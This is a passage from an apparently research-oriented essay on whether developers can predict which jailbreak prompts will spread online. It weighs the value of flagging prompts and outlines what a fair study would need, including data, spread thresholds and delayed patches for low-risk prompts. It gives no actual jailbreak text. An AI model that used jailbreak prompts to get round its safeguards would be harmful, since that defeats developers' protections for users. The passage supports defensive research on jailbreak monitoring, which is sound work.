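The predictor could still save a lot of work. A developer who examined the 58 flagged prompts would find eight of the ten that would spread, but would probably find one or none by examining 58 at random. Whether the predictor is worth using depends on how the developer responds to each flagged prompt. If every response is equally burdensome, responding to all 58 is worthwhile when catching one spreading prompt early justifies more than 58 ÷ 8, or 7.25, responses. Adding a flagged prompt to a filter's training data could easily meet this standard. Closing the account of everyone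 who posted a flagged prompt probably wouldn't, since 50 of the 58 prompts would not spread.

Forecasts may be less valuable for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because a developer can test prompts automatically. It could run every prompt in a collection of 1,000 on its own model and train its filter on the ones that worked, without predicting which would spread. A forecast would mainly help with work that takes people's time, such as finding out why a prompt succeeds or rushing out a patch that might block harmless requests.

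Popularity is also the wrong way to prioritize the most dangerous jailbreaks. If a prompt could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer should deal with it even if only one person will ever use it.

### What a real test would need

A fair test would have to include the prompts that failed to spread. Researchers would need to collect every new prompt as it appeared on a fixed set of forums, servers and websites. If they started with famous jailbreaks and worked backward, they would learn what successful prompts had in common but not how many failed prompts had the same features.

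Before making any forecasts, researchers would also have to define what counts as spreading. They could say a prompt has spread if at least 1,000 different accounts try it, or a closely similar version, within 30 days. They would have to decide in advance how similar a version must be to count.

For each prompt, researchers would record the time and place of every post, its votes and views, the poster's audience, and the prompt's success rate on several chatbots that week. They would also need the dates of patches, which only the developers know for certain. The predictor could use only data available on the day of the forecast. Researchers should test it on months later than those in its training data and compare it with a simple rule, such as choosing the prompts that gained the most copies in the past two days.

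Existing archives are too small to test such forecasts. If 1% of prompts spread widely, the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected would include about 14 that did, and a test with 100 widely spread prompts would need an archive of about 10,000. Small samples can make comparisons between methods unreliable. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's smaller sample, one method caught three of the 11 flaws and the other caught four, and a different way of breaking ties could have reversed the order.

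The saved copies of Jailbreak Chat could support a small pilot study of whether recent votes predict later ones. But Piet and colleagues note that some days have several copies and others have none, so a sudden rise in votes might be hard to date.

A full test would probably need several chatbot companies to count uses of the same prompts without releasing private conversations. They could delay patches for a random selection of low-risk prompts, such as those that only make a chatbot swear, to see how they spread when nobody intervenes. The results might not apply to dangerous jailbreaks, which attract different users, but companies couldn't responsibly leave those unpatched for an experiment.
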